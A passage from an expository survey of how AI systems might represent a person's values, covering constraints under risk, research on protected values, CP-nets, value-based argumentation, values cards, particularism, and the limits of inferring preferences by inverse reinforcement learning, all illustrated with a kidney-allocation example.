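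The limit could instead apply to the risk that falls on any one person. In Huemer's example, a soldier can end a war in several ways but may not impose more than a 10% risk of wrongful death on anyone. The soldier may not shoot a man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian. But the soldier may let a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million civilians, because each inhabitant faces a risk of only 10%. This seems to be a decisive objection to limits on individual risk.

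Another proposal is to ignore very small risks. Chad Lee-Stronach's *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) defends strict priorities against the objection that they lead to unacceptable decisions under risk, and Martin Smith develops its approach. Suppose preventing a death takes strict priority over curing headaches, and a drive to buy painkillers has a one-in-ten-million chance of killing someone. Under a plain lexicographic ordering, nobody may make the drive, however many headaches it would cure. If people may treat risks below one in five million as zero, they may make the drive, but curing any number of headaches still wouldn't justify a certain death.

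Smith then imagines ten million identical pills, one poisoned and the rest painkillers. The chance of handing a friend the poisoned one is also one in ten million, so the rule permits giving the friend a pill, which seems much less acceptable than the drive. The result also depends on how someone lists the outcomes. If each pill is listed separately, every outcome falls below the limit, and ignoring them all leaves nothing on which to base a decision. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, calls this problem partition sensitivity. Smith proposes judging whether a risk is negligible by how abnormal the outcome would be rather than how improbable. A fatal crash on a short drive would be abnormal, whereas drawing the poisoned pill is no more abnormal than drawing any other. Ana would then need a view on what is normal among kidney patients, which may be harder to get from her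 than a percentage.

Huemer's own solution is to stop treating the constraint as absolute. If a definite bribe counts against an act with some finite weight, a 5% chance of a bribe counts with 5% of that weight. With a weight of 100 years per bribe, Ana counts 5 years against each doubtful transplant and 10 against the pair, so if each is worth approving alone, both are worth approving together. The drawback appears in the third row of the table, where B buys a kidney by funding other people's. Huemer sees no evidence for an absolute position over a moderate one, in which only extreme circumstances outweigh a reason like the one against bribes, but an absolutist will cite the third row as evidence.

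Strict priorities work best when the condition is easy to check. Benavoli and colleagues note that a literal "do not kill" rule could stop a robot from driving to fetch coffee, because any drive might kill someone. They consider a shutdown command easier to handle because its meaning is fairly clear and people can prepare for the consequences, as airlines do by having a pilot ready to take over from the autopilot. Ana could likewise forbid giving kidneys to patients whom the investigators have formally found to have paid. A finding is either in the file or not, so her rule would no longer involve probabilities. But the investigators would still set a threshold for her when they decide how much evidence a finding requires.

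### Do people mean "never"?

Psychologists call a value protected if its holder refuses to trade it for other things, particularly money. Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, propose that such values come from rules about actions rather than from concern for consequences alone. Someone with a protected value for forests may refuse to buy shares in a logging company even if the purchase would not affect any trees. Offers to trade these values can cause offence. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues describe work by Tetlock and others (2000) in which participants responded to proposals to exchange sacred values for money, known as taboo trade-offs. They reacted with moral outrage and "moral cleansing", reaffirming the value through good deeds. If an assistant asks Ana how many years of life would excuse a bribe, she might get angry rather than give a number.

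Outrage does not prove that a value is absolute. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, tested this in seven experiments. In the first, an interviewer read 13 acts to 50 students, who on average called 57% of them unacceptable however great the benefits. The share of students who rejected an act in this way ranged from 28% for eating tuna from boats that kill dolphins to 90% for dumping factory waste in a river. The interviewer then asked for a benefit that would justify each act. The students could think of such a benefit for about half of their protected values, but they withdrew only about 10% of those values.

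A later experiment had more effect. Some participants looked for justifications for half of the items on a list, and the share of protected values among those items fell from 48% to 34%. The share among the other items hardly changed (46% to 47%), so participants did not extend the exercise to them unprompted.

Low probabilities weakened protected values too. In the sixth experiment, 49 people took the role of an official deciding whether to approve genetically engineered wheat. The possible harms ranged from stomach aches to the extinction of several species, and the benefits from higher farm profits to halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries. Baron and Leshner counted a value as protected if the person said the wheat was acceptable only if it caused no harm, or was unacceptable even then. The table shows how often people approved the wheat when the benefit was certain.

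| Chance of harm | No protected value | Protected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 86% | 43% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 8% |

The right-hand column is roughly what thresholds would produce if different people set them at different levels. But in 57% of these cases people refused even a one-in-ten-million risk, so some people do hold to zero tolerance. Some of those who accepted the risk may have rounded it down to zero. As a check, the seventh experiment also varied the amount of harm, for example from one dolphin to 125. The amount affected people's answers about as much for protected values as for ordinary ones, although it should make no difference if a value is truly absolute.

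Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held". Their evidence supports this for many people, though the samples were small and consisted mostly of students, and the instructions openly invited exceptions. The order of the questions also mattered. In the seventh experiment, people accepted violations of their protected values 36% of the time if they judged the specific risks first, but 18% if they first answered questions about the values. An assistant that records that someone would "never" accept something should therefore test this with small risks and small amounts, and expect the answers to depend partly on how it asks.

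It should also find out whether the "never" is about Ana's own acts or about what happens. Suppose that approving one bribed transplant would prevent five others. A filter on her acts would rule out the approval, while an ordering that counts all bribed transplants would require it. Ritov and Baron's *Protected values and omission bias* found in three experiments that people with protected values were especially averse to causing harm themselves, compared with letting it happen. Another paper, *Protected Values*, found the reverse in environmental scenarios, where people with such values tended to prefer acting, and the values more often involved duties to act than prohibitions. Because the results are mixed, a designer can't assume either reading.

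### Compromises in a war dilemma

Many experiments on moral dilemmas offer only two extreme options, so they cannot show whether people would settle for something in between. In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) gave 1,745 people a dilemma with intermediate options. A country is certain to win a war. If it fights only with conventional weapons, 6 million soldiers will die. If it bombs cities and kills 4 million civilians, the enemy will surrender at once and almost no soldiers will die. It can also choose a level of bombing in between, which saves about six soldiers for every four civilians killed. Participants judged 21 versions with different numbers, then the same 21 with a change in who had supported the war or volunteered for it.

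Someone who follows an absolute ban on bombing civilians would give the same answer every time. Only 367 people (21%) always gave the same extreme answer, and that figure includes those who always minimised total deaths. About 71% chose a compromise at least once. Accidental answers can't explain these compromises, because most people who compromised did so repeatedly.

Their choices were also consistent. Guzmán and colleagues checked each set of 21 answers for contradictions, such as treating one outcome as better than another in one version and worse in the next. When both civilians and soldiers were unwilling participants, 59% of those who compromised had no contradictions at all, whereas simulated people who answered at random had a median of 61. A plain weighted sum of lives can't produce these compromises, because with a fixed exchange rate it favours one extreme or the other, or is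 indifferent among all the options. The formula that fitted the average answers gives each further life of the same kind less weight. It is close to

$$v = \sqrt{0.61\,c} + \sqrt{0.39\,s}$$

where *c* is the number of civilians spared and *s* the number of soldiers saved. In the example, the formula favours sparing about 2 million civilians and saving about 3 million soldiers. The weight on civilians rose from 0.61 to 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered, and fell to 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war.

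Guzmán and colleagues presented the results as evidence against the psychologist Joshua Greene's suggestion that an emotional alarm against killing innocents works as a non-negotiable command. Greene replied that his theory does not rule out compromises. In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answer that it still cannot explain why the compromises are so consistent. The narrower result matters more for building a value model: most people do not apply a strict ban on killing civilians when they can see the harm it would cause and have a middle option. However, the study asked for gut feelings about an imaginary war, and some participants might endorse the ban after reflection.

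### Inferring constraints from behaviour

An AI system could also try to work out Ana's constraints by watching her. Scobee and Sastry (2020) proposed a method for this in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method assumes that the analyst already knows the person's goal, and looks for prohibitions that would explain why they don't pursue it in the most direct way.

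Suppose the analyst knows Ana's scoring rule and sees her choose patient A, who scores 12, over patient B, who scores 13 and paid. The Bradley–Terry formula gives this choice a probability of 27%, and ten such choices a probability of about two in a million. If the analyst adds a ban on choosing patients who paid, A is the only option left and all ten choices become certain. The algorithm considers only constraints that permit everything the person did. It adds the one that most increases the probability of the observed behaviour, and repeats this until further constraints increase it only slightly.

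The method can choose only among the candidates it has. If every patient who paid also came from abroad, "no foreign patients" would fit Ana's choices equally well. A penalty of 100 years would also fit them almost perfectly, so the data could not show whether she means "never" or "only for an enormous benefit".

Benavoli and colleagues found a related problem in learning strict priorities from comparisons. Whether a person wants an AI system to shut down depends on whether they have just told it to. If the training data leave out the command, the system learns whichever answer was more common and applies it in both situations. Even if the data include the command, they may contain too few examples for the system to learn that obedience comes before every task. Benavoli and colleagues recommend specifying the top level by hand and learning only the lower level from data. For Ana, that would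 mean asking her directly about bribes and using her choices to estimate how much she values years and dependents.

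## Principles, conditional rules and reasons

Ana's trade-off rate and her ban on bribes don't show how her preferences change with circumstances or why dependents matter to her. Computer scientists and philosophers have developed several structures that can represent conditions and reasons. Unlike a weighted sum, most of them don't specify how much each consideration matters.

### Preferences that depend on conditions

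Suppose the hospital can transplant an ordinary kidney today or wait some months for a better match that would last longer. Ana thinks a patient with dependents should have the kidney now, because the family needs that person well, but that anyone else is better off waiting. An additive formula can't express this, because the value it gives to speed can't depend on whether the patient has dependents.

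A conditional preference network, or CP-net, represents preferences that depend on other variables. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues designed the format in *CP-nets* (2011) for people who lack the patience or ability to state a full utility function. For each variable, the user says which other variables affect her preferences about it, then ranks its values for every combination of values those other variables can take. Each ranking holds only when everything else is equal.

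| Variable | Condition | Ana's preference, all else equal |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | None | Someone with dependents over someone without |
| Timing | The recipient has dependents | Now over later |
| Timing | The recipient has no dependents | Later over now |

These three lines are enough to rank all four combinations:

1. a recipient with dependents, now
2. a recipient with dependents, later
3. a recipient without dependents, later
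4. a recipient without dependents, now

The middle two differ only in the recipient, so Ana's preference about recipients decides between them.

The ranking also places treating someone with dependents at the wrong time above treating someone without dependents at the right time. Ana never stated this preference, and nobody asked her to compare the two faults. It follows from the format, which gives a variable priority over any variable that depends on it. Boutilier and colleagues find this somewhat surprising. Anyone who checks a CP-net with Ana should therefore show her the full ranking as well as the three lines.

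Indifference can cause a worse problem by making stated preferences contradict each other. If Ana says she doesn't care who the recipient is but keeps both timing preferences, then combination 1 is better than 2, 2 is as good as 3, 3 is better than 4, and 4 is as good as 1. This makes combination 1 better than itself, so no ranking fits what she said.

CP-nets also don't represent trade-offs. Ana prefers more years to fewer and dependents to none, but patient A has more years and patient B has dependents. The network doesn't rank the two patients, because its preferences only apply when all else is equal. CP-nets suit decisions in which someone can set each variable freely, because a computer can then find the best combination by going down the network and picking the preferred value at each step.

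CP-nets also suit duties that apply only after someone has broken another duty, which is the subject of *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020). Ana might hold that no briber should get a kidney, but that if one does, the hospital must report it. A CP-net can rank reporting above silence when the ban has already been broken, whereas a filter that removes bribers is no help once a briber has had the transplant.

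### Arguments that serve values

A CP-net records when Ana prefers something but not why. Value-based argumentation records reasons, in the form of arguments that attack one another. In Bench-Capon's *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, each argument promotes or defends a value, and the person ranks the values. An attack defeats its target unless the target's value ranks higher than the attacker's.

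Ana's case has two arguments. One supports giving A the kidney because A would gain four more years, and it serves the value of length of life. The other supports B because two people rely on B, and it serves the value of care for families. Each argument attacks the other. If Ana ranks care for families higher, the attack on B's argument fails and the attack on A's succeeds, so B gets the kidney. She can still agree that extra years are a good reason to choose someone while giving care for families priority.

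Some arguments are acceptable however the values are ranked. Suppose a doctor points out that A's 12 years came from another patient's file and that the true figure is seven. This argument also serves length of life, so it defeats the argument for A however Ana ranks the two values, and the argument for B is always acceptable. Bench-Capon calls such arguments objectively acceptable and proves that they also occur in less obvious cases. Suppose P attacks Q, Q attacks R, and R attacks P, where P and Q serve one value and R serves another. R is then acceptable under either ranking. If R's value ranks higher, Q's attack on R fails. If the other value ranks higher, R's attack on P fails, so P defeats Q and nothing is left to defeat R.

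This is useful for an assistant that doesn't yet know its user's priorities, since it can act on objectively acceptable arguments and ask only about the rest. But a ranking of values doesn't include amounts, so if families rank above length of life, no number of extra years can outweigh them, as under a strict priority. If Ana leaves the two values unranked, both attacks succeed and she can defend either choice. That fits her inability to rank patients D and E, but it also removes her clear preference for B over A.

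### Tying a value to something a program can check

An argument can serve the value "care for families" without defining what counts as caring for them. *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) proposes a value taxonomy with general values at the top, more specific meanings below them, and properties that a program can check at the bottom. Ana's taxonomy might run from "care for families" through "no child loses a parent" to "the patient has at least one dependent". Each entry has an importance score, which in the paper's examples ranges from −1 for a value the person opposes to 1 for a value of the utmost importance.

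Osman and d'Inverno's main example is uHelp, an app through which members of a community ask each other for everyday help. A group of single parents in Barcelona understood fairness as balanced give and take, so nobody could keep asking for help without offering it. In a community that supports older people, the older members were meant to feel free to ask, so fairness meant dividing the work evenly among the volunteers. The taxonomy lists both meanings under "fairness", and each community scores them for itself. Osman and d'Inverno imagine the community for older people scoring balanced give and take at zero, and the single parents later adopting both meanings, with scores of 0.8 and 0.7.

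To measure how well a behaviour fits the values, a program multiplies the degree to which the behaviour satisfies each property by that property's importance, then averages the results. In the paper's example, a community satisfies balanced give and take to degree 0.5, with importance 1, and even division of work to degree 0.9, with importance 0.5. The score is (0.5 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5) / 2 = 0.475. If we use Ana's corrected weights as importance scores, 0.8 for years out of 20 and 0.2 for having any dependents, A scores 0.24 and B scores 0.26. These are half their totals under the weighted sum, because the average divides by two, so the method is still a weighted sum and has the same limits. The taxonomy adds a written record of how the word for a value is linked to the properties the program tests.

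Translating abstract values into formal properties can introduce mistakes. Osman and d'Inverno expect the people concerned to agree on the abstract values and engineers to write the properties. They describe balanced give and take as not asking for more help than one offers, but their formula requires requests divided by offers to be greater than 1, which rewards the members who ask for the most. This is probably a slip. Readers can catch it because the formula is written out, but a single parent who approved only the label would have missed it.

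The importance scores can also mislead. In the simplest version, a general value's importance is the average of the scores directly below it. If Ana gives one meaning of "care for families" a score of 0.9 and then adds a minor one at 0.1, the general value's score falls from 0.9 to 0.5, although she cares about families no less than before.

### Values cards

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes a value by what a person pays attention to when choosing. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, it excludes merely instrumental criteria. Someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend may check that it is open and quiet enough for an intimate conversation, but only the intimacy counts as a value. The paper records each value on a values card, which has a title, a one-line summary and a short list of things to attend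 to. Two people who both name honesty as a value can have different cards, one about the limits of the evidence and the other about speaking from the heart.

Few people describe their values this way unprompted, so a chatbot built on GPT-4 interviews them:

1. The participant picks one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT. A Christian girl is considering an abortion, a parent has a son who won't do his homework, or someone wants to know what weapons the January 6 rioters used.
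2. The chatbot asks what ChatGPT should consider in its answer.
3. If the participant replies with a rule or a slogan, the chatbot asks what they pay attention to when they act on it, or what good the rule protects. If they get stuck, it asks for a personal story or for someone they admire.
4. The chatbot checks that the items on the list matter to the participant in themselves and are not only means to something else.
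5. A separate prompt turns the list into a card, which the participant can change until satisfied.
6. The software looks for an existing card with the same meaning. If it finds one, it shows the participant that card and asks how well it represents what they care about.

Ana might start with "family comes first". When the chatbot asks what she attends to, she mentions children who would grow up without a parent, and whether anyone else could look after them. Her decision rule ignores whether anyone else could look after them, because it counts every dependent the same way. The card therefore helps identify a question to ask her, but it can't settle the choice between A and B because it doesn't include how much each consideration matters.

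Klingefjord and colleagues tested the process on 500 people, representative of the United States in age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes, and 97% ended up with a card. 89.1% felt well represented by the process as a whole. The closest measure of whether participants endorsed the cards was taken after the software had merged duplicates, when 95% felt well represented by their card. Merging left 85 distinct values, so most participants were approving a card that came from someone else's interview. Either many people share these values, or the cards are general enough for almost anyone to accept. A comparison with randomly chosen cards would help distinguish these explanations, but the study reports none. It also did not test whether a card predicts its owner's choices.

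The one full transcript shows how a card can lose an important condition. A participant began by saying that abortion is murder and, after several questions, described turning to the Bible for guidance. The chatbot produced a card called "Religious Adherence", about helping users to follow their religious beliefs. The participant accepted it only for Christians, explaining that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate the participant's own. The chatbot asked twice more, got the answer "Yes but only with fellow Christians", and submitted the value. The transcript shows no change to the card to include this condition, which a CP-net could have stored in two lines.

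Throughout the conversation, the chatbot also suggested what the participant might value, and the participant mostly agreed. Edelman and colleagues warn that after a long dialogue with an AI system, it is hard to distinguish what people would have said themselves from suggestions they merely accepted. Their warning is about free text, but it applies equally to a card a chatbot has written.

### Thick models in more detail

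For Edelman and colleagues, values cards are one example of a thick model. They describe four ways to give such a model its structure:

- **Limiting what a value can be about.** Values cards do this when they exclude criteria that are only means to an end.
- **Requiring a link to real situations.** If Ana had copied "family comes first" from a campaign poster, it would not count until she could connect it to a moral situation she had faced or use it to justify an action.
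- **Testing for basic fitness.** Honesty passes, for example, because it tends to be useful for different people, in different contexts and over time.
- **Requiring improvement.** A new value can replace an old one if it corrects an error or omission, or explains how to balance two values that conflict. Respect for the listener, for instance, can explain when honesty should give way to tact.

The last of these could help an assistant that works for Ana over many years. Suppose she once counted every dependent separately, but stopped when she decided that losing a parent is as terrible for one child as for two. A preference model would record only that her choices had changed, while a thick model could record the change as a correction and treat it differently from a change that followed a month of persuasive advertising.

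Someone still has to judge which changes in values are improvements. In the second half of the 2024 study, called Moral Graph Elicitation, participants read stories about a person moving from one value to another and said whether that person had become wiser. GPT-4 wrote the stories, with instructions to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people.

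Edelman and colleagues write that people already use thick models in alignment research and in the design of institutions, but they admit that few implementations exist. They present one case at length, the values-card study. They list several open questions, including whether values elicited this way can reliably guide an AI agent in ways that users would endorse.

### When people accept an exception

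Ana's ban on paying to move up the list is a rule about a queue, and people often make exceptions to such rules. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, recruited 407 people online and kept the answers of the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant read about a queue at a deli, a bathroom or an airport security check. The scenarios included 25 reasons in total for going straight to the front, such as replacing a dropped spoon, needing sugar urgently because of diabetes, or having a flight that leaves in 20 minutes. Participants said whether going to the front was acceptable in each case and rated its effects on the people involved.

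The share of people who approved of cutting in varied by degrees from case to case. Approval would have been low in every case if everyone had followed a flat ban, and the cases would have split into a clear yes and a clear no if everyone had allowed an exception for people who don't want the queue's main service. The judgments were most closely related to ratings of how people would fare if everyone in the same situation cut in. The benefit to the person cutting in had no clear effect.

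A CP-net cannot represent this kind of reasoning, because all its variables are things that people have preferences about. Awad and colleagues extend it with facts about the situation and with evaluations that depend on those facts. Suppose a patient's brother paid a bribe without the patient's knowledge. The payment and the patient's ignorance are facts. A judgment about what would happen if everyone could buy places for their relatives is an evaluation, and it might well lead Ana to refuse. The extended model also allows a preference to depend directly on a fact, as when someone rejects all queue-jumping at airports without considering the reason.

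This evidence is seriously limited as a basis for modeling one person. Participants could answer only yes or no, so the gradations come from disagreement between people. If 60% of participants accept an exception, each participant may still be following a rigid rule, with different people following different rules. Awad and colleagues also built their model from the pooled answers and did not test whether it predicts any individual's judgment of a new case.

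### Can a list of principles ever be complete?

Moral particularists think all these structures start from a mistake. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known of them, argues that moral judgment does not depend on principles, because a fact that favours an act in one case can count against it, or be irrelevant, in another. In his example, having borrowed a book is normally a reason to return it to the lender, but it stops being one when the borrower learns that the lender stole the book from a library.

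Ana's principle about families is open to the same objection. If a patient is violent towards his children, having dependents no longer counts in his favour. She can add an exception for violent parents, but that won't cover a patient who adopted a child purely to improve his chances of a kidney. A particularist will say that no finite list of exceptions can cover every such case.

Conditional rules can represent a reason that favors an option in some cases and counts against it in others. For example, a CP-net can rank patients with dependents higher when the dependents are safe with them and lower when they are not. Such rules have difficulty with exceptions that nobody has thought of yet.

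Defenders of principles reply that a rule can hold by default, applying unless something in the case defeats it. Dancy himself accepts that some facts count in a particular way by default. Value-based argumentation works like this because people can add an argument when a new fact comes to light without changing the old ones. The objection that the adoption was a trick promotes fairness, so it fails if Ana ranks families above fairness, but the objection that the child never came to rely on the patient succeeds because it promotes families.

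The particularist can answer that defaults still require judgment, since somebody has to notice that the adoption matters. The queue study suggests that a few general questions, about who loses and what would happen if everyone did the same, might produce exceptions that no one had listed. But answering those questions about a new case also takes judgment. Learning from examples instead of rules doesn't remove the difficulty either. Awad and colleagues point out that written rules go wrong in unusual circumstances, and that systems trained on examples go wrong when an exception looks very different from their training data.

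The objection is therefore strong against a model that treats its list of principles as finished, but much weaker against one that applies its rules by default and refers unusual cases to Ana. The second model must recognise which cases are unusual. If it uses a neural network to do this, Ana can read her rules but not the part of the system that decides when to set them aside.

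## What a person's choices cannot show about their values

Ana could spend hours answering questions about her principles and trade-offs. It would be much less work for her if a system inferred her values from watching her decide. The standard technique is inverse reinforcement learning, which Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues used to learn drivers' weights. It searches for a reward function that would explain what the person did. A reward function gives each action in each situation a number.

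Economists developed a similar method independently. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that both fields assume people maximise their expected reward, apart from random shocks. The largest published application they know of is in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

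More than one reward function fits any behaviour. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward leaves the best option unchanged. Observing the person in more varied situations resolves some of the rest. But people make mistakes, and this creates a kind of ambiguity that no amount of observation can remove.

### Opposite values, identical choices

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a pair made up of a reward function and a planner. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour, and includes all the person's biases and errors as well as their sound reasoning. An observer sees only the behaviour. When Ana gives the kidney to patient B, who scores 13 under her rule, over patient A, who scores 12, at least four pairs fit her choice.

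| What Ana values | Reward for A | Reward for B | How she reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score under her rule | 12 | 13 | Picks the highest reward |
| The exact opposite | −12 | −13 | Always picks the lowest reward |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | Picks B whatever the rewards are |
| Doing whatever she in fact does | 0 | 1 | Picks the highest reward |

We could extend every row to cover all the choices Ana will ever make, and each would predict her perfectly. But an assistant would behave very differently depending on which row it used, because it would pursue the reward function that row assigns to Ana without copying her mistakes. Under the second row, it would give each kidney to the patient she considers least suitable. Under the third, it could do anything, and under the fourth, it would copy her choices, including her errors.

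The general theorem is that any behaviour is consistent with any reward function, because a planner could ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behaviour. Even complete knowledge of what Ana would do in every situation therefore would not determine her values. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite an earlier proof that, whatever the assistant does without knowing the reward function, there is at least one possible reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible assistant could.

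The ambiguity arises even when no one is perfectly irrational. In another of their examples, Alice has a poker hand that loses only if Bob holds one particular pair of cards. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and think Bob probably doesn't have those cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and infer from his confidence that he has them. An observer could watch how she plays when she already knows Bob's cards, but would still have to assume that she understands the game and is trying to get what she wants.

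### Why the simplest explanation can be the wrong one

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by taking the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the pair. They show that, by this measure, the idea that Ana always does the reverse of what she wants is not needlessly complicated, although it looks that way.

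1. Take the simplest pair that fits Ana's behaviour. Running its planner on its reward function produces the behaviour, so a program for the behaviour is at most slightly longer than the program for this pair.
2. A few more lines turn the program for the behaviour into the third row of the table, with a reward of zero everywhere and a planner that always outputs the behaviour. A few different lines give the fourth row.
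3. Both of these pairs are therefore almost as simple as the simplest pair, whatever that is.
4. Now take the true pair, put a minus sign in front of the reward function and make the planner reverse the sign again. The behaviour is unchanged and the program is barely longer.

Because of the fourth step, simplicity can't distinguish Ana's values from their opposite. The proof requires a programming language that can express these operations briefly. Someone could invent a language with a very short code for the true pair, but they would already have to know the true pair.

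Armstrong and Mindermann go further and conjecture that the true pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, so a preference for simplicity would count against it. They argue that it has to include the exact size of every bias and account for details such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This is less convincing, because a program that reproduces Ana's behaviour also has to reproduce the effects of her biases, and the true pair might be the shortest way to do that. A similar argument would count against physics, because a "law" that lists every event in history fits the evidence as well as the real laws do. These objections do not refute the fourth step. An assistant also needs more than correct predictions, because it acts on the reward function without the planner.

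More records of the same kind don't help either. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) considers systems that learn from an archive of someone's past. Suppose two possible versions of Ana would leave identical archives but want different actions taken today. A method that uses only the archive is equally likely to pick a given action for either version. Its chances of picking the two actions add up to at most 100%, so it is wrong at least half the time for at least one version. According to the paper, a reliable statement from Ana, an experiment or a justified assumption could tell the two versions apart.

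### Adding assumptions about how people reason

Researchers usually assume that people choose well apart from random errors, as in the Bradley–Terry model. This rules out the second row of the table, because someone who always picks the worst option is not making random errors. The assumption also works badly when errors are systematic. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. An analyst who knows that people underestimate how long tasks take can conclude that the student wanted to finish on time, but one who blames the missed deadline on a weakness for short-term rewards might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night.

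Shah and colleagues tested whether a system could learn the biases instead of assuming them. Their simulated agents moved around a grid with flaws such as overconfidence and short-sightedness. The system still had to assume either that the agents were close to optimal or that it knew their rewards in some of the tasks. Learning the bias could give better results than assuming the wrong one. But the system had to use a neural network as an approximate planner, and the network's inaccuracy worsened the results far more than learning the bias improved them. With a more accurate network, learning the bias might improve the results overall.

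Any such assumption about how preferences produce behaviour will be at least slightly wrong. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) derive exactly how far behaviour can depart from each standard model before the inferred reward function becomes faulty. They think it is practically impossible for a simple model to fully capture how preferences relate to behaviour. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) therefore examines whether a small error in the model of behaviour causes only a small error in the inferred values.

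Armstrong and Mindermann call some of the missing assumptions normative because they define what counts as a mistake. Suppose the patients' files include photographs of their children, and Ana chooses parents less often when the hospital removes the photographs. This experiment shows that the photographs influence her, but not whether they bias her or remind her of something she values. Settling that requires a normative assumption. People seem to share many of these assumptions, which is why they often agree about when someone is being irrational, but a system cannot learn them from Ana's choices alone.

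### Priorities that concern the whole rule

Someone who reasons perfectly can also have values that individual choices don't reveal. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) models a person who has several priorities and no single ranking that combines them. Each priority has a weight for its importance and ranks complete decision rules, which specify what to do in every case.

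Saving as many people as possible is a separable priority, because the choice that best serves it in one case doesn't depend on the choices made in others. Proportionality is inseparable, because if two hospitals should each get a fair share of the kidneys, where the next kidney should go depends on where the rest go. Making sure that nobody ends up with too little is also inseparable, as is treating two patients alike when they differ only in ethnicity.

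Suppose two kidneys become available near North hospital, and each could go to a patient at North or at the more distant South hospital. Maya and Tom sit on the committee that writes the allocation rule. Maya cares only about short transport. Tom gives a weight of 0.1 to short transport and 0.9 to an even split between the hospitals.

| Rule | Short transport | Even split | Maya's total | Tom's total |
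|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both kidneys to North | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| One to each hospital | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Both kidneys to South | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An analyst asks Maya and Tom about each kidney separately. Maya says North both times, since each kidney sent there adds 0.5 to her total. Tom doesn't know where the other kidney will go. If it goes to South, choosing North raises his total from 0 to 0.95. If it goes to North, choosing North lowers his total from 0.95 to 0.10. The average effect is a gain of 0.05, so Tom also says North both times. His concern for an even split cancels out in the average, leaving only his slight preference for short transport.

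Maya's larger gain should make her answers more consistent, but the analyst doesn't know how consistent either of them is in general. If the constant in the Bradley–Terry formula is 2 for Maya and 20 for Tom, both choose North 73% of the time. The analyst would then recommend sending both kidneys to North, which is ideal for Maya but gives Tom 0.10 when he could have had 0.95.

Flanigan and Si prove that this holds in general. When a priority cancels out exactly, no number of single-case comparisons can reveal its weight, which could be anything from zero to just under one. A better algorithm would not help, because the answers don't contain the information.

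Choices can also mislead when the effects don't cancel exactly. Suppose Tom cares only about proportionality and wants 60% of the kidneys to go to North. We can measure a rule's fault by the squared distance from that target, which is 0.16 if both kidneys go to North, 0.01 if they are split and 0.36 if both go to South. Choosing North for one kidney reduces the fault by 0.35 if the other goes to South and increases it by 0.15 if the other goes to North. North is better on average, so Tom chooses it each time, and the analyst again sends both kidneys to North, although Tom would much rather split them.

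These results assume that people weigh everything the rule might do elsewhere equally. A real Tom might remember his first answer and choose South the second time. Flanigan and Si suggest that some of the apparent inconsistency in people's answers comes from such priorities. The analyst could also distinguish Maya from Tom by asking one question about the whole rule: should both kidneys go to North, or one to each hospital?

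### Being torn and not caring

Forced comparisons also hide how much the options matter to a person. You might be unable to say whether a runaway trolley should hit your mother or 1,000 strangers because both outcomes are terrible, and unable to say whether it should hit a plastic bag or an old sandwich because neither matters. The Bradley–Terry model can't represent this difference because it uses only the gap between two scores, which could be close to zero in both cases.

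Flanigan and Si add up the evidence for each option separately. If the total across the options is below a threshold, the person is indifferent. If the total is high enough but the difference between the options, as a share of that total, is below a second threshold, the person is in conflict. Both thresholds are 0.25 in this example.

| Evidence for the first option | Evidence for the second | Total | Difference | State |
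|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.35 | Prefers the first |
| 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.05 | Conflict |
| 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.05 | Indifference |

The last two rows have the same difference, so Bradley–Terry predicts the same answers for both. Bradley–Terry is the special case of this model in which all priorities are separable and both thresholds are zero. Conflict is similar to incommensurability, because slightly improving one option may not resolve it.

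To see whether real people experience this, Flanigan and Si reexamined the 20 kidney interviews by Keswani and colleagues, each of which included three comparisons. They found signs of indecision in 18 interviews, eight of which had them in at least two comparisons. The signs included phrases such as "probably" and "I guess", so the count may overstate how many people were torn. Other signs were unmistakable. One participant said "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision" about choosing between a patient who had a dependent and would live 10 more years and a patient who had no dependents and would live 20.

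### What forced answers cost

Flanigan and Si then simulated a system that learned how much weight people gave to five features of a patient. They used 40 random sets of weights, and the system chose the most informative questions it could. In the first simulation, people had to pick a patient even when they were undecided. The table shows how much worse the system's later choices were than the best available, as a share of the gap between the best and worst patients.

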